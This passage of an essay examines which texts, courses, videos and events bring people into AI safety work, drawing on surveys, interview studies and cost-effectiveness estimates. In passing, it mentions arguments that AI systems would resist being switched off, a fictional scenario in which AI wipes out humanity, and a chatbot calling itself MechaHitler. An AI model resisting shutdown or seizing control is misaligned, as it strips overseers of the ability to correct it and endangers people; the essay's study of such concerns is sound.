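That survey gives a rough test of how stable such answers are, because people answered both an open question and one based on the list of 34. Of 50 respondents whose answers Rose examined closely, about 10 ranked something from the list above an item they had earlier named among the most important influences in their whole lives. Local and student groups came first or joint first on the open questions, but fourth or seventh once people saw the list. Open Philanthropy itself rose from thirteenth or fifteenth without the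 list to first or second with it. Seeing the list may have reminded people of real influences, or it may have led them to rate whatever they liked.

### Which years the answers describe

Most of the influences in the 2020 survey seem to date from 2015 to 2018. Asya says the 2023 survey mainly captured those from 2020 to 2022, and advises against treating the figures as up to date. By 2023, the complete Sequences had been available for 14 years, but the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course had held its first large round only in 2021, and many people who took it would still have been students or looking for work.

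Its five mentions, and the six for MATS, therefore can't show that these programmes matter less than Yudkowsky's writing. Hobbhahn, for example, joined MATS only in the year of the survey. The totals also can't show that Yudkowsky still brings people in at the same rate. Asya thinks that before 2023 many more people found AI safety through effective altruism, and that newcomers now more often find it directly. Groups and websites that recruited for effective altruism in 2021 may not rank as high in a survey of people who arrived in 2026.

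The delay may be getting shorter than the two to four years typical of the 2020 survey. A reply under Asya's post describes many people, including some university students, who began useful work less than a year after they got involved. If that is now common, a survey today could cover courses and texts from as recently as 2025.

### How to find out

The easiest improvement would be to record what newcomers have read and whom they know when they start a course. The course could then contact everyone again after one, three and five years, including those who dropped out or went into other fields. This would address faulty memories and the absence of people who left, but it would not show what anyone would have done without the course.

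University groups started at different times, and some at top universities didn't exist until 2016 or later. Researchers could therefore count how many graduates of each university went into AI safety before and after its group began, and compare the change with that at universities without a group. The comparison would be misleading if students tend to start groups when interest is already rising, which seems likely.

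A lottery would give more convincing evidence. Suppose BlueDot found 2,000 applicants it was willing to teach and offered places to 1,000 of them at random. Three years later, it could count how many in each group worked on AI safety and ask everyone the open question from the 2023 survey. If 120 of those offered places were in the field, compared with 90 of the others, the course would have added about 30 people. If 60 of the 120 named the course among their top four influences, it would have added about one person for every two mentions. Researchers could then roughly estimate how much mentions of similar courses in ordinary surveys overstate their effect.

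Even this study would be imprecise. With 1,000 people in each half, the 95% interval for the number of recruits added would run from about 3 to 57, so each mention could correspond to anything from a twentieth of a recruit to nearly a whole one. With 4,000 in each half, the range would narrow to roughly 28% to 72% of a recruit. BlueDot may be the only organisation in the field big enough to attempt the larger version, and it would have to turn away thousands of people it wanted to teach. They could still read the course materials free online, so the study would measure what the discussions, deadlines and contacts add to the reading.

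Nobody can run the same study on HPMOR or the Sequences, because anyone can read them online. Researchers could instead mail a printed copy to a random half of the students who join a university society, and compare what the two halves do next. Few would go on to careers in AI safety, so the study would have to measure an earlier step, such as applying for a reading course within a year. It would need about 1,800 students to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share who apply from 15% to 20%.

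## Do machine learning researchers find these texts persuasive?

Machine learning researchers seem to prefer introductions to AI safety written by other machine learning researchers, and to dislike those that argue most directly that AI could end humanity. The career surveys missed nearly everyone who read a text, was unconvinced and carried on with their work, but a few people have questioned machine learning researchers directly. They mostly tested short readings, so their results are better evidence about the arguments that *Superintelligence* and the Sequences share than about those texts as a whole.

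### Which readings they liked

In 2022 Vael Gates, who had come to AI safety through a research centre at Berkeley, and a colleague tested several introductions to the subject in a pilot study, described in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (2022). They invited randomly chosen authors from three large machine learning conferences, including NeurIPS. About 28 people rated each reading from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

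Jacob Steinhardt's blog series *More Is Different for AI* came first. A talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Stuart Russell. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard did poorly, and Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI did worse. With so few raters, the order in the middle means little. If people's ratings of a text typically varied by 1.5 points, its average would be uncertain by almost 0.6 points either way.

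In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and wanted to hear from people who worked on AI. They disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces are popular among effective altruists, so an effective altruist who sends a colleague a personal favourite may pick something the colleague doesn't find persuasive.

But the study measured whether people liked the readings, not whether the readings changed their minds. As one LessWrong commenter pointed out, an article that had nothing to do with AI risk could have won. Steinhardt hardly discusses the risk until the last of his four posts. Another commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read him and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment was a field of research. The question about agreement doesn't help much either, because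 a reader who already agreed with everything in a text would give it the top score without having learned anything from it.

Someone else defended the milder texts, arguing that a researcher who starts thinking about related problems might be more open to hearing about extinction a few months later, or might work out the argument alone. This is plausible, but Gates didn't follow up with the readers. A commenter feared that the suggestion would lead people to choose arguments because they convinced researchers rather than because they were true.

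The authors' reputations may have affected the ratings too. A researcher may call an idea deep if it comes from a respected colleague but speculative if it comes from a stranger. One commenter suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped, but Gates doubted there would be enough money or access to researchers. Gates's own talk did well, but Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid the participants. Gates thought this made little difference, because the participants had criticised the talk and the other readings quite freely.

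### Talking to 97 researchers

Gates had already tried explaining the arguments in person. In February and March 2022 they interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. All but five of the researchers had submitted papers to one of two big conferences the year before. Gates first reported that 39% had heard of AI alignment, and a later count from the transcripts gave 41%. About three quarters had heard of AI safety in some form. These figures are out of date, since Gates collected them before the release of ChatGPT.

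Gates put two arguments to the researchers. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both. Responses to the second argument were split about as evenly.

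Thirty of the 55 who accepted the first argument had not heard of alignment before. They accepted it after a conversation in which they could raise objections and get answers, which suggests that newcomers can follow the case without weeks of reading. Some of the 30 may only have been polite, though, and calling an argument valid in an interview didn't commit them to anything.

Those who rejected the arguments usually objected to a particular step. Some expected engineers to solve alignment in the normal course of building AI, or to catch any faults in testing. Others thought nobody would give a system an objective that made it resist being switched off, or that people would supervise it too closely for its resistance to matter. Several said humans have alignment problems too.

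Five or six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates 2022) reports that 51% of them said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. ChatGPT can't explain these results, because it hadn't been released yet. But Gates had no comparison group and didn't ask which way people's beliefs had moved, so the 51% could include researchers who came away convinced that people worried about AI were confused.

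Gates also looked for ways to predict who would be receptive. Researchers who had heard of AI safety or alignment were a little more likely to accept the arguments, but this didn't predict whether the interview would have a lasting effect. The best predictor was whether people said at the end that they had changed their minds. When Gates asked whether they would work on alignment, many seemed to think the question was whether they had room for a project close to their current research. Gates concluded that such people need specific technical problems more than general philosophy. None of those who later did something new at work had told Gates they were interested in alignment research.

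### Does knowing more make people worry more?

A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. The 111 respondents had graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, so only about one in ten answered. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and roughly ten were AI safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the fellowship that funded the survey.

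At least 37% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself. Of all those asked, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well and 16% knew a little. The share who had heard of it is probably higher than 37%, because the other 63% had either never heard of it or heard only the name. The abstract incorrectly gives this share as only 21%, which leaves out everyone who knew less than fairly well.

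Field found that people who knew the idea better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with it accounts for about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in that opinion. He found a larger gap on whether "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than people) agreed, compared with 41% of the rest.

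Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. The results are consistent with this, but they could equally reflect the selection effect, with worry leading people to the reading. People who find AI frightening probably have more reason to look up instrumental convergence than people who find that fear silly.

The safety researchers alone could also account for much of the pattern, since they know the terms and work on the risks of AI. About 23 people knew instrumental convergence well, and 29% of them thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, against 41% of the others. Suppose seven of the 23 were safety researchers, none of whom held that view, and the other 16 held it at the same 41% rate as everyone else. The share for the whole group would still be 29%, even if knowing the term made no difference to anyone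 outside the field.

People can worry about AI risk without knowing the vocabulary. Few respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Most (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43% thought people generally overstated those risks.

### A randomised test

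To find out whether reading changes minds, researchers have to decide who reads what. Field did this in the same survey. Participants rated nine statements about AI, read a short passage and rated the statements again. The software assigned each of them at random to one of four passages:

- Stuart Russell's *Myths and Moonshine*, which summarises the fears about alignment.
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that deals mostly with other technologies.
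- Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future.
- A *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor human extinction and served as the control.

Readers found Russell the most convincing. Opinions moved slightly towards concern after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. One participant complained that the passage offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extending a trend line into the future, saying that anyone who could do that reliably would be rich.

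Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two passages only if the difference is at least about 0.84 standard deviations. On the statement about overstated risks, that is a full point on a five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading makes the test more sensitive, though how much more depends on how steady the answers are. Even so, Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

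Participants also spent less than five minutes reading, so the result doesn't refute what defenders of the Sequences claim for 40 hours of reading them. But it counts against the hope that one well-chosen extract will persuade sceptical engineers.

### What larger surveys add

Many researchers take the alignment problem seriously without treating it as their main worry. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 respondents who had published in leading AI venues. When the survey described the problem in Russell's words, 41% called it very important, according to the LessWrong post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*.

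Far fewer researchers bring up extinction unprompted. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, about 3% were concerned about existential risk, while 11% mentioned malicious use and 7% mentioned jobs. A larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap between this 3% and the 77% in Field's survey. An engineer can easily and sincerely agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe while worrying much more about fraud.

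None of these surveys recorded what people had read. A researcher who rates alignment as very important may have finished *Superintelligence* or seen Russell's description for the first time in the questionnaire.

### A reader who tried

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, the effective altruist mentioned earlier who read two books on AI risk and remained undecided, was a data scientist in Finland. By 2022 she had a master's degree in computer science and about five years of experience in machine learning. She helped run Finland's effective altruism group and wanted to understand why her friends there were so worried about AI.

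Hyvärinen first tried reading about AI risk after a philosophy student recommended *Superintelligence* and the work of Paul Christiano in 2019. She searched for Christiano and found *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known research paper that seemed to her like a list of good practices any company would adopt anyway. She borrowed *Superintelligence* from the library and soon gave up. For a while she assumed that "AI" at work and "AI" in effective altruism were different things. The AI she knew from work was a limited statistical tool that needed suitable data, while her friends' version seemed to need only more computing power.

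She finished the book in 2021, and it made her take AI risk less seriously. She was especially put off by a proposal to give a machine values resembling those of AIs that aliens might have built elsewhere in the multiverse. Bostrom offers this as a last resort, but it made her doubt the more sensible chapters too. She found one sentence on MIRI's website more convincing than the whole book. It suggested that civilisation might depend on people's ability to write code that works the first time.

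She liked Russell's *Human Compatible* much more. It persuaded her that people could approach the subject sensibly, though the danger still seemed far from any method she knew. A friend who researched algorithms also read both books. He thought *Superintelligence* "a bit nuts" and Russell clearly sane, and decided to stay out of "this AI business".

Then she took AGI Safety Fundamentals. She had asked for a group that included someone from industry, but didn't get one. In discussions she found herself playing an "AI safety compatible" version of herself who used the right slang and hid her doubts. After meetings she felt relieved that nobody had noticed. A facilitator would probably have thought she was engaged. She did learn the standard objections to easy solutions, and she came to accept that building a safe AI would be very hard, but not that the danger deserved priority over other problems.

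Hyvärinen wondered whether other practitioners had found something in the texts that she had missed. She messaged five people on the course's chat forum who seemed to have worked in machine learning before they took up AI safety, and four replied. Three of them fitted that description, and all three said *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them. The fourth objected in the comments under her essay that they hadn't mentioned the book. She explained that she had left them out because they had become interested in AI safety before machine learning. So the accurate result is three out of the four who replied, and the fourth had read the book and thought well of it.

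Everyone she asked was taking a course on AI safety, so the group probably included few readers who had found Bostrom boring. Her friends' answers may be more revealing. When she asked what they had read before they became convinced that AI risk was important, most said they had always thought so and had started reading for that reason.

She didn't consider herself a neutral judge either, because she wanted to be convinced. If the people worried about AI risk were right, her skills would be useful and a community was ready to welcome her, whereas if they were wrong, effective altruists had made an enormous mistake and she might have to leave a movement she loved.

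### The wrong audience or a weak argument?

Hyvärinen's story gives some support to the idea that these texts were written for other people. She wanted to know where the training data came from and how accurate a system had to be, which Bostrom hardly discusses. Richard Ngo, who designed the course, replied that he found neither *Superintelligence* nor *Human Compatible* very persuasive. He had created the course partly out of frustration with how badly people in the field explained the problem to practitioners. He also corrected a passage in the course after she complained that it described an AI as deceiving people when they had merely misjudged its behaviour.

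*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 AI safety experts, explains that many of the field's views exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. Someone who reads everything on the list will still miss those views.

The other possibility is that the arguments are weak and people who build AI systems are quicker to notice. In Field's survey, the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others. But the researchers who accepted Gates's arguments had a higher average h-index, a measure of how much scientists publish and how often others cite their work, and they tended to come from higher-ranked universities. Gates tested many relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these results could be due to chance. Still, it seems unlikely that only people who don't understand machine learning find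 the arguments persuasive.

The intended audience can't fully explain researchers' reactions, because Russell is one of the best-known AI researchers and wrote for readers like Hyvärinen, who still wasn't convinced. The most popular reading in Gates's study may also have done well because it made more modest claims. If researchers accept only texts that leave out the argument that AI could destroy humanity, they object to the argument rather than the style.

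On the present evidence, better writing would probably get more researchers to consider the whole argument, and many would then reject one of its steps. That would still be progress, because someone could then answer the objection or concede it. But it wouldn't show who was right, since readers can accept a bad argument or reject a good one because they dislike philosophers.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by writing two versions of an argument that make the same claims, one with thought experiments and one with examples from real systems, and giving each to a random half of a sample. If the second version changes more minds, the style was part of the problem. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, or about a third of a point on Field's scale, would take roughly 350 people. Only 8% of those Field invited got past the reading, so the researchers would need to send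 about 4,400 invitations at that rate. They should also survey everyone again six months later, and ask those who remain unconvinced which step of the argument they reject.

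## Do videos, online essays and events now do the same work?

Videos now inform people in much the way long texts once did, and they reach far more of them. One video from 80,000 Hours had 8.9 million views by December 2025, while Habryka guessed that HPMOR had hundreds of thousands of readers or more. But few video makers know whether their viewers go on to a course or a job. Workshops reach very few people, though some attendees can describe exactly how one changed their career.

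### Millions of views

80,000 Hours started a YouTube channel called AI in Context in 2025. Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd announced in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* that it would "inform, entertain, and energize" people about the risks of AI and what they could do about them. The first video is 34 minutes long and retells *AI 2027*, an online scenario from earlier that year. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research within a few years, and in one of two endings they wipe out humanity.

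*Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reports that the team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The average view lasted a little over nine minutes, and the views totalled 1.4 million hours, enough time for 35,000 people to read all of the Sequences. HPMOR may still have taken up more of people's time, since 300,000 readers who finished it would have spent about 13 million hours on it, though very few of those hours would have been on AI.

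The video cost about $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched. A second one, about the episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, cost slightly more, or about 40 cents per hour watched, and had 2.7 million views. Messinger guesses that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour reading the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers watch more passively, and fewer of them are the people the organisation most wants to reach. On that guess, the first video cost between 33 cents and $33 for the equivalent of an hour's reading. Messinger considers even the higher price cheap compared with other programmes that 80,000 Hours thinks worthwhile.

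Messinger admits that the team lacks good data on who is watching or whether they do anything differently afterwards. The team wants viewers to act on what they learn but isn't sure what to ask of them. The first video brought the channel about 197,000 subscribers, yet visits to the 80,000 Hours website fell in 2025. In its *Half-year update*, 80,000 Hours attributes the fall to a cut in marketing. Too few viewers visited the site to make up for that cut, but this doesn't show that they lost interest.

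The organisation knows more about its job board. It surveyed 91 employers and learned of about 181 people who had found jobs through the board. It could ask people who apply for jobs listed there what they have watched.

There is also little evidence that the videos persuade people. Of the viewers who clicked like or dislike on the first one, 97.3% clicked like, but people can enjoy a frightening story without believing it. Some commenters called it speculative or alarmist, and others insisted that language models only predict text and could never become superintelligent. A scenario shows how a catastrophe could happen, but a sceptic will still ask why anyone should expect it to. One critic complained that the video didn't make an argument.

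The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about existential risks, has surveyed people about its media work. On average, 22% changed their minds about whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and the change lasted. This is direct evidence of persuasion, but the group was evaluating its own work. Its claim to have persuaded 1.8 million people rests mostly on newspapers' circulation figures, which its founder thinks may be too high.

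### What a minute of watching is worth

Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), tried to work out which channels give donors the most for their money. Chen works for Manifund, which funds such videos and was considering funding more. Abramovitch, who helps to choose its grants, did the calculations. For each channel he estimated

adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × *A* × *F* × *M*

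and divided the result by what the channel had cost.

*A* is the value of the audience, where a random person in the world counts as 1. Abramovitch suggested that *A* could reach a billion if the only viewer were the American president. *F* is how well the video conveys its message compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. *M* measures, from −1 to 1, how closely the message matches the one the scorer wants people to hear.

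Suppose a 30-minute video gets 100,000 views and people watch a third of it, the share Abramovitch assumed when creators gave him no data. People then watch a million minutes in total. Multiplying by scores of 4, 0.5 and 1 gives two million adjusted minutes, or 200 per dollar if the video cost $10,000. He estimated that good channels got 150 to 300 per dollar. A dollar spent promoting a YouTube video buys about 8 unadjusted minutes, and a dollar spent paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10.

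The best results came from AI Species and The Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money, and from well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Abramovitch subtracted each channel's income from its costs. He estimated that The Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast, cost $750,000 and earned $500,000, so the subtraction tripled its score.

The audience scores matter just as much, and they are guesses. Miles's audience got a 12, while the audience of Rational Animations, an animated channel that had spent about $4.4 million, got a 4. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and nearly all of them thought of Miles first. A few said they worked in AI safety partly because of his videos. Their answers are the analysis's only evidence that viewers went on to jobs in AI safety. Abramovitch met most of the people he asked at a shared workspace and a social event in San Francisco,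 where he would not have found viewers who did nothing after watching.

Creators found mistakes in the data. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips from interviews on TikTok, calculated that his clips had received 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, not the 18 in the ranking. He had an obvious interest in a higher figure, but he also noticed that the ranking's figure for one podcast, 17 million views, was the total for its entire channel, and that the podcast itself had about one million.

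Miles said he had received only about $300,000 in grants, whereas Abramovitch had put his costs at $1 million. The ranking also left out his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computing channel. Miles estimated that these had about twice the watch time of his own channel. By his reckoning, he was at least twelve times as cost-effective as the ranking suggested. The estimates differ partly because Abramovitch counted the value of Miles's time as a cost.

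Another critic objected to counting every minute equally, since the first minute someone spends on AI risk probably matters far more than the hundredth. The critic ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, which put Trazzi's short clips first with 217 and AI in Context second with 36. Abramovitch asked in reply when anybody had last acted on a video under a minute long. He thought a book, which takes about 1,000 minutes to read, deserved more weight than a video because reading takes more effort.

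If he is right, long texts have an advantage that view counts can't measure. But long texts also select for people willing to make the effort, and those who put in 1,000 minutes may be the ones who would have acted after ten.

Trazzi proposed instead counting what viewers do. A YouTuber called Siliconversations made a video urging people to email their political representatives about AI, using a tool from the group ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. Rational Animations worked with ControlAI on a video that got 1.4 million views, but Trazzi believes it produced far fewer emails because it didn't press viewers to send them. His measure suits campaigns better than recruitment, because viewers can send an email in seconds but may take years to change careers.

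### Podcasts and public essays

Podcasts take more of their audience's time than videos do. According to *Changes to the 80k podcast*, the 80,000 Hours Podcast had about 127,000 subscribers after eight years. AI in Context gained more than that from a single video. But someone who follows hours-long interviews is probably more committed than someone who subscribes to a YouTube channel, and podcasts introduced 15% of the people who joined effective altruism in 2020.

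A podcast can also matter because of who listens. Chen wanted to include Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives, because his show reaches important people. Abramovitch left him out because he thought few of the episodes were about AI safety. None of the people he had asked for names had mentioned Patel either.

Online essays resemble the older texts more closely. Wait But Why's article on superintelligence (2015), Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025) are all long, but they are about AI from the start and assume no background. The Wait But Why article convinced Ondrej Bajgar that AI would be enormously important, years before he worked on safety. Asya lists the other two among recent popular works but gives no readership figures. Both came out too late for the 2023 career survey, and Field's experiment used a passage from *Situational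 Awareness* that was too short to test the whole essay.

Many people have learned about *AI 2027* without reading it. The BBC World Service made a successful video about the scenario, and the YouTuber Mithuna made one that did about eight times as well as her average. Trazzi first heard of it in an interview on Patel's podcast. He then read the full text while listening to the audio version, and later watched two videos about it. He understood many more details from the text, but the videos made the story more vivid for him. In a survey of how people first heard of the scenario, his answer would be the podcast, even though the interview depended on the written text.

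| Route | Audience | Evidence of what people did next |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context, first video | 8.9 million views, 1.4 million hours | About 197,000 subscribed; no data on courses or jobs |
| AI in Context, second video | 2.7 million views, 419,000 hours | About 50,000 subscribed; no data on courses or jobs |
| Robert Miles's own channel | About 773,000 hours | A few people credit it in part for their careers |
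| Siliconversations, video on emailing representatives | At most 80,000 views | More than 2,000 emails |
| 80,000 Hours Podcast | About 127,000 subscribers | No figures in the announcement |

### Why a workshop may be a safer bet

Asya considers events and programmes a good bet for a wider range of people than writing or video, which depend much more on a few enormous successes. AI in Context is one of those successes, with at least 178 times as many views as its makers had expected. Luck can't explain everything, since the second video also did well and both had professional film crews.

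According to Asya, events work by introducing newcomers to people who already work on AI risk, ideally one to one. Someone who has read about it for years may think of it as an interesting subject for other people to work on. At a workshop they meet others at the same stage who are about to change careers, and start to consider doing the same.

Max Nadeau, who was already worried about AI in high school, went to a small retreat near San Francisco in 2022. Another guest, Tao Lin, offered him a job as a teaching assistant at a machine learning bootcamp and gave him three weeks to learn the material. Nadeau had planned to stay for three days but stayed for six weeks. The job led to an internship, where he met the person who later hired him at Coefficient Giving. He called the retreat "extremely random" and said it greatly accelerated his career, which suggests he might have reached the same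 position more slowly without it.

Adam Kaufman thinks he got his job at Redwood Research partly because he talked with its chief executive in a hot tub at a student retreat. Aric Floyd, who now presents the AI in Context videos, said the organisers of the workshop that won him over had spent an almost absurd amount on each guest. He took this as a sign that they really wanted him to think about the problem.

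That expense is a reason to compare events with videos carefully. Suppose a workshop cost $160,000, as much as the first AI in Context video, and changed the careers of four of its 40 guests. The video would do equally well if it changed one career for every 2.2 million views. An organiser can easily keep in touch with 40 guests, but nobody could spot those four people among millions of viewers. Workshops may therefore look better partly because their successes are easier to find.

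Asya's team also pays for many of these events, and Asya chose which stories to tell. None of them is about a guest whom the event didn't change. Asya still wants funders to support content, and the post's list of useful projects starts with more high-quality writing and video about AI risk, especially for new audiences.

Texts and events often influence the same person. Gabriel Wu got a copy of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* when he arrived at Harvard. He then joined seven to ten students who met every week in a dining hall to talk about threats to humanity's survival, and went on to workshops, a bootcamp and eventually a job in alignment at OpenAI. When Asya asked what had mattered most, he gave most of the credit to students who had believed in him and kept telling him to apply for things. He didn't mention the book, though it may have led him to join the group.

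### Objections to recruiting at all

The commenters who disagreed with Asya on LessWrong mostly objected to recruitment as a whole. One expected AI research to advance so quickly that perhaps half of the people who start studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI, so they would spend less on the earliest stages of recruitment. Someone replied that most of the good these people do comes from helping others understand the situation, not from research. The first commenter accepted that their argument was weaker for policy and communications, but thought people who couldn't contribute to research would struggle to find mentors.

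If time is that short, the slowest routes lose most of their value. Neel Nanda read HPMOR at 14 and started working on AI safety only after university. A reply to the objection conceded that it applied to some extent to work with high school students, and giving novels to olympiad winners is that kind of work. A 40-hour book is less of a problem for an adult, who could finish it in a month and apply for a job.

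Another commenter had met dozens of people who felt pressure to move into AI whatever their skills, and asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should do so. One reply was that the field also needs managers, recruiters and policy researchers. Another mentioned two doctors with public health backgrounds who were now doing exceptional work on AI, though we can't tell from these two cases what their former patients lost.

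Others worried that recruits would end up making AI more powerful. One defender imagined 10,000 researchers doing that and 1,000 working on safety. If a programme added 500 to each side, the ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. But AI might also arrive sooner with 500 more people building it, and a better ratio doesn't guarantee that safety research will be ready in time.

The same defender cited figures from MATS, where 49% of former participants worked on alignment or control, 29% did independent alignment research and 1.4% worked on making AI more capable. A commenter who appears to work at MATS gave a less favorable ratio from its long-term career data, with eight people in safety jobs for every one in a job making AI more capable.

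One of the objections does bear on the choice between texts and events. Its author thought some recruitment was predictably very good and some predictably very bad, and suggested judging it by where it sends people. On this view, recruitment is bad when it leads people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, and good when it puts them where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. By that test, a clear essay that leaves its readers in their existing jobs could do more good than a workshop full of introductions to AI companies.

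### When the news does the informing

People can learn from the news, rather than from a novel, that some experts fear AI. 80,000 Hours now reassures readers making the case for working on AI risk that many people are already worried. That fits Asya's impression, in March 2026, that more newcomers were coming straight to AI safety. Neither gives figures for where applicants or the public first heard of the danger, and Asya's surveys are too old to show how much the news has changed this.

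News coverage has probably made some of the argument easier to explain. In 2007, Yudkowsky had to persuade people that a computer might do something its programmers hadn't intended. Anyone who heard about Grok's behaviour already knows of an example. But that example doesn't show why a more capable system might resist being switched off, or why passing a safety test might not prove much. Someone who knows AI only from the news can be very alarmed and still have no answer to a friend who says the company will just fix it.

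Using the news to introduce AI risk can also distract people from it. Some viewers of the MechaHitler video thought it was too hard on Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, and others thought it was too easy on him. That is a reasonable thing to argue about, but it's a different question from whether anyone can control a machine smarter than its makers. A novel about a boy wizard avoided this distraction because it didn't involve a chief executive readers already had opinions about.

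Long texts are still useful for persuading people who want their objections answered and for preparing those who want to join the field. Reading courses still assign hours of reading, and even video makers need someone else to work out the argument first. AI in Context planned its next video around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. After reaching millions of people on YouTube, 80,000 Hours announced a new edition of its career guide for May 2026, a printed book from Penguin Random House with two new chapters on AI.
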